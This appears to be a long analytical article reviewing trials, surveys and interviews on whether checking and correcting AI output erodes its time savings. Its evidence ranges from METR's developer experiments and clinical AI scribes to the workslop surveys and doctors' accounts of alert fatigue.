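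How clinicians edit AI drafts can also affect their effort and the risk of errors. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists to answer patients' questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but was less precise and introduced errors. A doctor who asks the AI for a new version has to reread all of it, because the AI may have changed a sentence that was already correct.

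## Controlled experiments on working with AI and without it

Replies in the logs may be quicker because the messages were easier, rather than because of the AI drafts. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which tasks or workers get AI. Both groups then have a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so a difference in average time that is too big to be luck must come from the AI. The timing covers the whole task, so the difference includes the time workers spend prompting, waiting, checking and reworking before they hand over the result.

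If researchers randomise tasks, each person does some with AI and some without it. Differences in speed between people then don't distort the comparison, so a few participants can be enough. But the comparison is biased if using AI changes how someone works without it, for example because a doctor remembers the tool's advice and applies it to the next patient. Randomising workers, as UC San Diego did for AI-drafted replies, avoids this but usually takes more participants. With either method, most trials measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, since participants can ignore it.

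### Experienced developers who took longer with AI

In a controlled experiment in early 2025, the research group METR timed 16 software developers on 246 tasks from public projects they already helped maintain (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

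Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. Random assignment, equivalent to a coin flip, then allowed AI on 136 tasks and ruled it out on 110. When they could use AI, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for afterwards.

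Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers' mistake helps explain the slowdown. Anyone who noticed that the AI was slowing them down could have switched it off. Some may have noticed and not minded, because several said working with AI took less effort. But most seem to have misjudged the tool even after many hours with it, which is a good reason to distrust estimates of time saved that are based on workers' impressions.

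### How much of the slowdown was checking

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to label what developers were doing about every ten seconds. In the 44 tasks where AI was allowed and the recordings were usable, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without AI.

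Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI. Reviewing and cleaning up takes 9% of the 119, or about 11 minutes. Without those minutes the task would take 108, and without the waiting as well, about 103. On this rough arithmetic, checking could account for a little over half of the slowdown. The rest must come from other things, such as writing prompts and the somewhat longer idle periods in the recordings.

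The 9% probably understates the time lost to bad output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so most of the prompting and waiting produced nothing they kept. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and solving it by hand. Time spent running and debugging the AI's code may also have counted as ordinary testing. However, developers also reread and test their own code, so some of the checking would have happened anyway.

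The developers had high standards. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. They also knew undocumented details of their projects, such as why an odd-looking line was needed to keep older files working. The AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar tasks, and one developer who was new to a tool thought that AI had saved three hours. The result therefore applies to experts working on their own code, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to developers in general.

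Lack of practice might be another explanation. In a blog post, Willison notes that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor and suggests that they were still at the start of a steep learning curve. A quarter of the participants were faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools. Becker and colleagues also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, which makes a short learning curve unlikely. Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to acquire, which the trial could not test.

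### Four slowdowns from the same data

METR published the time for each task, and Lijo used this data to show that the size of the slowdown depends on the method.

| | Adjusted for forecast difficulty | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Average proportional change per task | 19% | 23% |
| Change in total hours | 24% | 34% |

The columns differ because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for those tasks and 106 for the others. The adjusted figures correct for this and are the better ones to use.

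The rows differ because times with AI were more spread out, which raised the total more than the average proportional change. Suppose that two tasks take an hour each by hand, and that with AI one takes half an hour and the other two hours. Halving and doubling cancel out, so the average proportional change (here a geometric mean) is zero, but the total rises from 2 hours to 2.5, or by 25%. METR reported the average proportional change, but an employer who pays for hours should care more about the total. The spread also matters in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, where occasional long tasks lengthen everyone's wait.

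Lijo also shows that, with only 16 developers, the result is borderline statistically significant. A method designed for small groups gives an interval of −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no slowdown. A slowdown is still much more likely than a speedup.

The data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. The range is wide because each developer did each task only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Suppose half the tasks done by hand take 1 hour and half take 3 hours, while half the tasks done with AI take 1.5 hours and half take 3.5 hours. AI may have added half an hour to every task. Or it may have cut the 3-hour tasks to 1.5 hours and stretched the 1-hour tasks to 3.5 hours, in which case it helped on half of them. The average increase is half an hour either way, so it can't show developers which tasks to use AI for.

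### Why the 2025 slowdown is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, many of them agents, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. The trial covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that by February 2026 the team had concluded that the design no longer worked.

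| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither figure would establish a speedup even if the trial had gone well. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that could take 2 hours with AI but would take 20 without it.

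Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI makes no difference to seven but cuts the other three to half an hour each, reducing the total from 20 hours to 15.5. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will show no saving. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this selection problem worse. One developer also completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done by hand.

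METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, and for these developers that seems right. But not every fault in the data would make the estimates too low. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was hard to tell how long a task took. Others chose different tasks to suit the AI, or produced work of a different quality with it. The second trial is therefore weak evidence about the size of any speedup, though the refusals suggest that many developers found the new tools much more useful.

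METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot counted only the time people spent actively working, which avoids the problem of developers doing other things while an agent runs. It didn't compare either model with working without AI, but a gain this large between two models makes it hard to treat the 2025 slowdown as a guide to current tools.

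### Notes that doctors check instead of write

An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. It saves time if the doctor can check and finish the draft faster than they could write the note themselves. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 27 sources, includes only two randomised trials. UCLA and the University of Wisconsin each published one in 2025.

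The UCLA trial compared two scribes, Nabla and DAX, with ordinary note-writing. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes, and doctors with either scribe reported less burnout and a lower workload. The review doesn't mention a time saving for DAX. As in the Stanford pilot of AI-drafted replies, a tool might make doctors feel less strained without making them noticeably faster.

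*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 doctors in which those who used a scribe went from 5.3 minutes per note to 4.8. Doctors in the same organisation who did not use the scribe also got faster, from 5.0 minutes to 4.7. The scribe users therefore improved by 0.2 minutes more, which is 12 seconds a visit, or four minutes over a day of 20 visits. Without the comparison group, the saving would have looked like half a minute per note.

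Smaller studies report larger time savings. One in the same review found that the scribe saved 1.8 minutes per visit among 19 clinicians, all of whom used it in more than 60% of their visits. People who use a tool that often are probably those it suits. *Beyond human ears* cites a median saving of 2.6 minutes per appointment among 45 clinicians, along with 29% less after-hours work on records. Either time saving would be useful, but neither figure comes from a randomised trial.

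In emergency care, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* analysed about 10,000 visits and found that scribe use was associated with 73 seconds less documentation time per visit, after adjusting for differences between patients. That would add up to 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift for a doctor who used a scribe with all 20 patients. However, the doctors chose when to use the scribe, and the study timed only documentation during the shift, so the result would exclude any corrections they made afterwards.

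Measurements of time saved reveal little about how much editing the notes need. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one doctor reported saving 15 minutes a day and another found the tool "far less time-saving" than expected. A third valued the scribe but said it "simply cannot create a final note product appropriate for closure and billing". The time savings above also don't show how many errors doctors corrected or signed without noticing.

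### AI advice during a patient's visit

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a large randomised trial in Kenya of AI that warns clinicians while they work. The trial included 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. For 52 of them, a large language model read what they entered in the patient's record and sent a red alert if something seemed wrong or harmful. The other 51 worked without it. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because officers could not be expected to forget the AI's advice from one patient to the next.

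The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The confidence interval for the difference runs from zero to one minute, so the tool may have lengthened visits slightly but did not cause long delays. Reviewers rated the notes of officers with AI as better, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could easily be due to chance.

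An expert panel also examined the AI's output for 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged the officers' response to be wrong in 72% of cases. These alerts were much better than the sepsis alerts in American hospitals, most of which are false alarms, but good advice was evidently not enough to make people act on it. The alerts may have taken little time partly because officers gave them little attention.

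Doctors in a busy emergency department used a similar tool less and less over four weeks. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot of SHAKED, which combines several language models to advise doctors. The researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. The study was early-stage and not randomised, so differences between the units could affect the results.

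*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs from an emergency department AI tool clinically appropriate. But doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% of their cases to 30% over the study. Use also fell within each shift, with the odds of opening the tool dropping by 28% for every extra hour at work. A doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both the unit with the tool and the unit without it. Consultations were about nine minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but that difference was not statistically significant.

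Yesil blames fatigue. Doctors late in a shift may instead have fewer new decisions to make and more patients to hand over. They might also have found that the tool rarely changed their minds, which would explain the fall in use over four weeks better than tiredness does. They kept using it selectively, with roughly three times the odds of opening it for radiology consultations. Reviewers in the queue model similarly save their checking for the drafts most likely to contain an error.

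AI advice may cause fewer delays when it supports a decision that staff have to make anyway. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of a tool that helps nurses decide how urgently each arriving patient needs care. After the tool was introduced, nurses became better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. The summary does not describe a randomised trial, so other changes in the department may have contributed.

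### How expert review shrinks a 90-fold speedup

OpenAI has calculated how checking the output changes the speedup from using AI for office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from professionals in 44 occupations. They gave the same assignments to AI models, and other experts compared the results without being told which were human. The calculation uses 220 of these tasks, but nobody timed professionals doing the whole job with AI, so it is not a trial.

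An average task took a professional 404 minutes. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times as fast, but an expert then took 109 minutes to assess it. Patwardhan and colleagues suppose that the expert accepts the AI's version if it is better than the human one, and otherwise does the task from scratch. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time by hand and w is the share of AI versions that the expert accepts. For GPT-5, w was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as doing everything by hand. If the expert instead asks for a new version after each failure until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes, and the speedup is 1.39.

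| Model | Share accepted | AI alone | Review, then redo failures | Review, then retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of these models but would still have slowed the expert down. At its acceptance rate, an expert who kept retrying would review eight versions on average, which would take more than twice as long as doing the task without AI. With a single try, the AI has to succeed about 28% of the time to save as much time as the review takes.

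The speedup of 1.12 is probably an underestimate, even for GPT-5. Other experts rated only about 29% of the AI versions that had lost to a human's as bad or catastrophic. Many of the rest were usable but not as good as the human's. If only the bad or catastrophic ones needed redoing, the expert would redo at most 18% of tasks, and the speedup would be about 2.2. Lijo puts the possible range at 1.12 to 3.56, depending on how much work a failed version needs. The calculation also counts the time an expert spends reviewing the AI's work but assumes that a human's work needs no review, although managers often review that too.

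Other assumptions favour the AI. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error, and it leaves out the cost of rare disastrous mistakes. The tasks also came with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, and a manager's real request may well be closer to the short version.

Better models raise w. If an expert accepted 80% of a model's work, and review took as long as before, the speedup would be about 2.1 with one try and 2.8 with repeated tries. A perfect model would reach only 3.56, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work. Further gains would have to come from faster review, or from models reliable enough that some work needs no review. Models that reliable seem some way off for demanding work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six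 recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Errors and reviewers that trials leave out

If a trial stops timing when a worker hands over the result, careless work can look like a time saving. Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They each saved 11.5 minutes but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred, so the AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants using it were 25% faster and did better work.

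The opposite can happen too. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Lijo's comparison, physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on reasoning. Measuring only time would make this look like a loss. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by having someone check the finished work from both groups without knowing which used AI.

METR's first trial came close to such a check, because other developers reviewed most of the code. According to Lijo, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task on changes after review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they could not. The difference may be due to chance. These figures also exclude the time reviewers spent finding the problems.

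Data from whole companies suggest that this omission matters. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers produced more code, but the companies' output of finished software did not rise as much. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A trial that timed each developer separately would have recorded the faster coding but missed the slower reviews. However, the companies chose when to adopt AI, so the study is weaker evidence that AI caused these changes than a randomised trial would be.

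Randomising tasks within a team can't fully solve this, even if the researchers add up everyone's time. When a reviewer spends an afternoon on one bad AI-assisted change, the next change waits too, and it may belong to the group without AI. Both groups then look slower, so comparing them hides the delay. To measure the delay, researchers would have to randomise whole teams and follow the work until someone uses it.

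## Surveys of hours lost to correcting AI output

Randomising whole teams to measure delays that pass between colleagues is slow and expensive. Surveying the colleagues is cheaper. These surveys have produced the best-known figures for time lost to bad AI output, including a cost of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. They have also produced some of the largest estimates of time saved.

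### What the workslop survey asked

In August and September 2025, BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. Respondents saw a description of workslop but not the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). They estimated how much of the work they had received in the past month fitted the description. Collins (2025) reproduces the question in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* The description covered work from colleagues that the respondent believed was AI-generated and that seemed to complete a task but was actually unhelpful, poor or low in effort. Such work might have looked good but been too long, hard to read, "fancy" or different in tone from usual.

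Forty percent of respondents had received AI output that needed correcting, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. Based on respondents' salaries, this time cost an estimated $186 a month.

The description also fits an accurate report that is merely too long. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, so some probably blamed AI for a bad memo that a person wrote, and others probably missed AI work that read naturally. Collins notes that about 10% of respondents said workslop made the sender seem more capable, trustworthy and intelligent, which suggests some people answered carelessly.

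The answers also seem to depend on how the question is worded. BetterUp reports that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop. But according to Axios, only 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality".

### Rebuilding the $9 million estimate

BetterUp's infographic *The hidden cost of workslop* applies the $186 only to affected employees, here the 40% who had received workslop. The first column below follows its calculation for a company of 10,000 people. The second counts only 20 minutes of each instance, for reasons explained below.

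| | All 116 minutes | Only 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost per affected worker | $186 | $32 |
| Yearly cost per affected worker | $2,232 | $385 |
| Yearly cost for 4,000 affected workers | $8.9 million | $1.5 million |

BetterUp rounds the first total to $9 million. Some accounts describe the $186 as a cost for every employee, which would make the total $22 million. Averaged over the whole workforce, the cost is about $74 per person per month.

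The $186 can't be the cost of a single instance either, because 1 hour and 56 minutes of work would then be worth $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year for a full-time worker. At a more ordinary $50 an hour, $186 pays for 3.7 hours, or about two instances a month. That is a small productivity loss, roughly 2% of an affected worker's time.

Respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, which is harder to reconcile with the survey's other results. If that average includes the 60% who had received none, the affected workers put the share at nearly 39%. At two instances a month, they would have received only about five pieces of work a month. They may have counted only substantial documents, or people may be bad at estimating percentages.

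### Two hours, or 20 minutes more than usual

Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, later told the journalist Katie Jacobs in AB magazine that each instance took nearly two hours, about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. This comparison changes the estimate considerably. It seems to come from the original survey rather than newer research. It also appears in BetterUp's article *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, which gives a slightly smaller sample (1,004 people) and a slightly shorter time per instance (1 hour and 51 minutes).

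If the recipient would have spent about an hour and a half on the colleague's work anyway, AI added only 20 minutes. That is about a sixth of the headline time, and it reduces the cost for the company of 10,000 from $8.9 million to about $1.5 million. This estimate leaves out any time the sender saved. If that was more than 20 minutes, the company saved time overall.

BetterUp's article words the comparison differently, as 20 minutes longer "than if the sender had done the work themselves". This could mean that the sender would have needed an hour and a half to do the job properly, and the recipient needed 20 minutes more than that to repair it. The recipient then loses nearly two hours, but the sender avoids an hour and a half of work, so the company loses about 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent producing the AI version. Under either reading, $9 million greatly overestimates the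 company's net loss.

The 20-minute figure is uncertain because someone had to imagine how the same job would have gone without AI. But it does address Collins's main objection, that the headline estimate has no such comparison. Collins reports spending well over two hours a month fixing bad work written by humans, and argues that people who send AI slop would probably send slop anyway. The researchers also did not ask respondents how much good AI-made work they had received or how much time AI had saved them.

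BetterUp calls the $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. Those costs may well be real, but a true minimum would have to subtract the time bad work took before AI and the time senders now save.

More recent figures are similar to the original ones. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of US desk workers in which 38% had received workslop. Those workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. If a sixth of that time is extra, AI adds about 35 minutes of work a month for each of them.

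### Hours spent fixing one's own AI drafts

*Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* (Boulette, 2026) reports that employees spend an average of 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output. It was published in January 2026 by Zapier, which sells software for connecting AI tools to other programs. The average comes to nearly 20 hours a month, about five times what an affected worker loses according to the BetterUp figures. Yet 92% of the same people said AI made them more productive, and 1% said it made them less productive.

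The two surveys use "workslop" differently. BetterUp asked about bad work from colleagues, while Zapier's figure covers revision of AI output in general, much of it presumably the respondents' own drafts. Zapier's figure also includes ordinary editing, such as checking facts and improving phrasing. A worker who would need six hours to write a report by hand might instead spend one hour prompting an AI and three hours correcting its output. That worker could truthfully report three hours of cleanup even though using AI saved two hours overall.

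Zapier's other results also suggest that hours of cleanup are a poor measure of harm. Employees with AI training spent about five hours a week on cleanup, compared with two for those without, but 94% of the trained group said AI helped them, versus 69% of the untrained group. A likely explanation, which Boulette also gives, is that trained employees use AI more often and for harder work. To tell whether a tool is error-prone, researchers would need to know the hours of cleanup per finished task.

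A polling company, Centiment, surveyed 1,100 AI users at US companies with at least 250 employees over two days in November 2025. The survey excluded people who had tried AI and given it up, so the sample favours positive answers. The stated margin of error of about four percentage points covers only random sampling error and doesn't account for this bias.

Zapier also has a commercial interest in both of its main findings, because it sells tools meant to preserve AI's productivity gains and reduce the cleanup. Its press release emphasises that 97% of workers with AI orchestration tools, the kind of product it sells, say AI makes them more productive (Zapier, 2026). Those workers' employers may also have better data, more training and more suitable tasks, which could explain some of the reported productivity. Zapier's commercial interest probably influenced which numbers reached the headline,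 though it doesn't mean that Zapier invented them.

A less prominent result of the survey is more direct evidence of delays: 24% of respondents said that low-quality AI output had led to a missed deadline or late work. The figure does not show how late the work was, or how often respondents would have missed deadlines without AI.

Zety's *Rise of Workslop Report* is harder to interpret. Zety, which sells a résumé-writing tool, reports that 66% of workers spend "up to 6 hours or more" a week correcting errors from workslop, which literally includes any amount of time. All 1,000 respondents had also encountered workslop before. If 40% of workers have encountered it, as in the BetterUp survey, 66% of them is only about 26% of the workforce. The report dates the survey to January 2025, months before the BetterUp and Stanford researchers introduced the term, so the year is probably a misprint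 for 2026.

Zety's results on stress show how much the form of a question can affect the answers. Of the same 1,000 respondents, 29% said in answer to one question that workslop contributes to higher stress, while 70% said in answer to another that it significantly or moderately harms their stress levels.

### AI work that nobody checked or disclosed

*AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes the largest of these surveys, a representative survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries led by the University of Melbourne. The survey has no estimate of hours lost. Of those who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time spent on mundane tasks, although many reported gains in efficiency or innovation.

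The 66% is the share of people who have relied on AI output without checking it, not the share of output left unchecked, so it includes someone who checks a hundred drafts and skips one. The research received funding from a partnership between the university and KPMG Australia. Consulting firms can profit from advising companies on how to control AI, but this survey is better evidence than the vendors' polls of how common these habits are, because its sample is large and representative.

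The Melbourne data also show a weakness in the workslop survey. In those data, 61% of workers had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55% had passed off AI material as their own, so recipients often can't know whether a document they are correcting came from a chatbot. Their counts of AI-made work depend partly on how well they can spot it, and bad AI work is probably easier to spot than good AI work.

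### Larger claims about time saved

Surveys that ask about benefits have similar problems. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR used.

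Speed can rise much more than value because people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and the other 36 hours on their usual work. They have done 156 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so they were 3.9 times as fast. But if the website isn't important, they have produced hardly any more value than before.

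One of the value questions was well designed to measure a net effect. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. A good answer covers the hours the respondent spent on checking and rework, since those were part of the month, but not the hours reviewers and colleagues spent on the results.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the survey answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI, though paying about 70% of participants an average of $200 may have attracted a wider range of people. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew developers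 in METR's first trial had misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points.

In health care, the best-known recent figure comes from Philips, which makes medical equipment and software that uses AI. Philips (2026) said in a press release that AI saves clinicians the equivalent of 16 working days a year. The full report, Philips' *AI in practice* (2026), shows that 46% of the doctors, nurses and physician assistants in a survey of 2,011 across ten countries reported this saving. Their savings averaged at least 132 hours a year, which Philips calculated by multiplying a median of 3 hours a week by 44 weeks.

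If the other 54% saved nothing, the average across all clinicians would be about 61 hours, or less than eight working days. The true average may be higher if some of the others saved a little, or lower if respondents overestimated their savings. Three hours a week is 36 minutes a day, whereas the large study of AI scribes found a saving of about four minutes over a day of 20 visits. The Philips figure should be higher because it covers every kind of AI tool, but nobody checked it against logs.

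In the Philips survey, 23% of clinicians also said that other demands quickly took up the time they saved. Their workdays would not have been shorter, but the time may still have been useful, for example if it went to another patient.

In the same survey, 69% of clinicians had needed to correct AI-generated misinformation, which Philips discusses in connection with patients who bring AI health information to appointments. Axios reports a similar complaint from the workslop survey, in which health care providers described long AI-written reports from patients who had diagnosed themselves using fitness tracker data. When clinicians estimate how much time an AI scribe saves them, they may not subtract the time they spend explaining why a patient's chatbot was wrong.

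### How the sender can gain while the recipient loses

Choudhuri and colleagues connect workslop to an old problem with office software, which can save one person time by giving work to another. Suppose a manager uses AI to write a report in half an hour instead of the usual three hours, saving 150 minutes, and the recipient then spends 116 minutes sorting it out. In a survey, the manager would accurately report a large saving and the recipient would accurately report a large loss.

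Whether the company gains depends on how many people receive the report and how much extra time each of them spends. If the sender saves S minutes and each of n recipients loses L extra minutes, the company saves time when

S > nL

If each recipient of the report loses 20 extra minutes, the company gains time with up to seven recipients. If each loses the full 116 minutes, it gains time only if there is one recipient. This calculation counts everyone's minutes equally, although managers' time usually costs more and others may be waiting for their decisions. In the BetterUp survey, 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of other staff.

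Senders may never find out about these losses. In Zety's survey, 49% of workers said they fixed workslop themselves rather than rejecting it or taking it to someone more senior. A sender who gets no complaint will assume the work was fine, and may report a productivity gain in good faith. About half of the recipients in the BetterUp survey thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable, and 32% were less willing to work with them again. These judgments give people a reason to hide their use of AI, which slows checking because the recipient doesn't know which kinds of error to look for.

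Surveys are good evidence on things people know firsthand, such as whether a document annoyed them and whether they sent it back. They are also the easiest way to find out who gets most of the bad work and how often people pass on drafts they haven't read. Net time saved or lost is much harder to estimate, because respondents have to imagine the same month without AI, include time that other people spent, and remember small savings as readily as a frustrating afternoon of corrections.

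Combining surveys with computer records could help, but only if researchers can match the two. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, had records of AI use and code changes for 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains, and a survey that asked 412 employees how many hours AI saved. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not tell whether the engineers who reported the largest savings had produced more. A survey that matched senders with recipients would be even more useful. If both reported their time on the same document, and on a similar one written without AI, researchers could subtract the time the recipient lost from the time the sender saved.

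## What nurses, doctors and reviewers describe

Interviews and incident accounts record how a particular alert or document held up someone's work, which people may remember exactly even if they can't say how many hours they lost to AI last month. One credible account is enough to show that a delay can arise in a particular way, and it often includes who had to wait, which an average leaves out. It can't show how often the delay happens, because people with complaints may be keener to be interviewed and journalists choose memorable cases.

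### Alerts that feel tiring and alerts that don't

Newton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for about half an hour each in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors did not notice some alerts, which one called "part of the furniture". They recognised others from a keyword or the layout and closed them without reading further. Some alerts took effort to deal with because the wording was ambiguous or the doctor had to leave the task they were doing.

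Doctors consistently felt tired only by the alerts that took effort. Many thought closing a familiar alert at a glance was efficient and did not find it tiring. They associated unread alerts mainly with danger to patients, and some had seen patients miss doses or be prescribed drugs they were allergic to. They associated alerts that took effort mainly with frustration and lost time. A hospital that looks for fatigue by counting quick dismissals will therefore find some of the danger but may overlook the doctors who are losing the most time.

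One doctor said that responding to an allergy alert means cancelling the order, stopping the task, opening the allergy section and working out what the information there means. Allergy and drug-interaction warnings also look alike, so it takes a moment to tell which has appeared. Another doctor said that someone holding six pieces of information in mind might forget two of them when interrupted. Elias and colleagues, who timed pop-ups at Duke, suspected that interruptions caused more trouble than reading time but had no data on this. The Australian interviews support their suspicion, although nobody measured how long it takes to recover the forgotten information.

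A doctor also said that if work does not move at a certain speed, patients get stuck or miss the chance to go home at a particular time. A few lost minutes could then delay a patient by several hours, for example if the hospital's transport has already left. An average of minutes lost per alert would not show these longer delays.

The doctors minded alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived together, sometimes up to ten in one encounter. The number of alerts was rarely a problem in itself. Timing also mattered, because a doctor who opens a chart for one specific purpose will probably dismiss a reminder to update the patient's resuscitation plan, even if the plan needs updating. The lack of an alert can also waste time. One doctor needed six clicks to find a single answer and would have welcomed an alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

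### Experience, shifts and colleagues

The more experienced interviewees said they felt less alert fatigue than when they started, because they now knew what an alert meant and could respond with less effort. One recalled often choosing "advice ignored" as a beginner without understanding why. Many of the doctors nevertheless believed that senior clinicians suffer more from alert fatigue. The most senior people in the study were registrars, doctors at least three years out of medical school, so the study can't show whether alert fatigue keeps declining with experience among consultants.

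Fatigue was worse at night and on after-hours shifts, when one doctor may cover several wards. It also rose at the end of a shift, which is consistent with doctors in the emergency department opening an AI tool less often with each hour they worked. It rose at the start of a shift too, when doctors did not yet know their patients well enough to answer the alerts properly.

Some doctors had no training in how to respond to alerts, so they copied their colleagues. One remembered watching others complain and click through alert after alert, and said that this "sets the scene" for a newcomer. New doctors also felt an unspoken pressure to be quick. Habits learned this way are hard to break. Some doctors read alerts more carefully after making a mistake, but one said that the habit of clicking through them returned after a long time without another mistake.

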